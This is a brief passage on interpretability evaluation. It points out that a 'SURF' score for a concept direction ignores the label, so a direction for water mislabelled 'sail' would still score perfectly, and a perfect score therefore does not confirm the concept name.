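If somebody labelled that direction "sail", the SURF score would stay perfect, because the calculation doesn't use the label. The explanation of a network that relied on water would then have correct numbers but the wrong concept name, so a perfect score doesn't show that the name is right.
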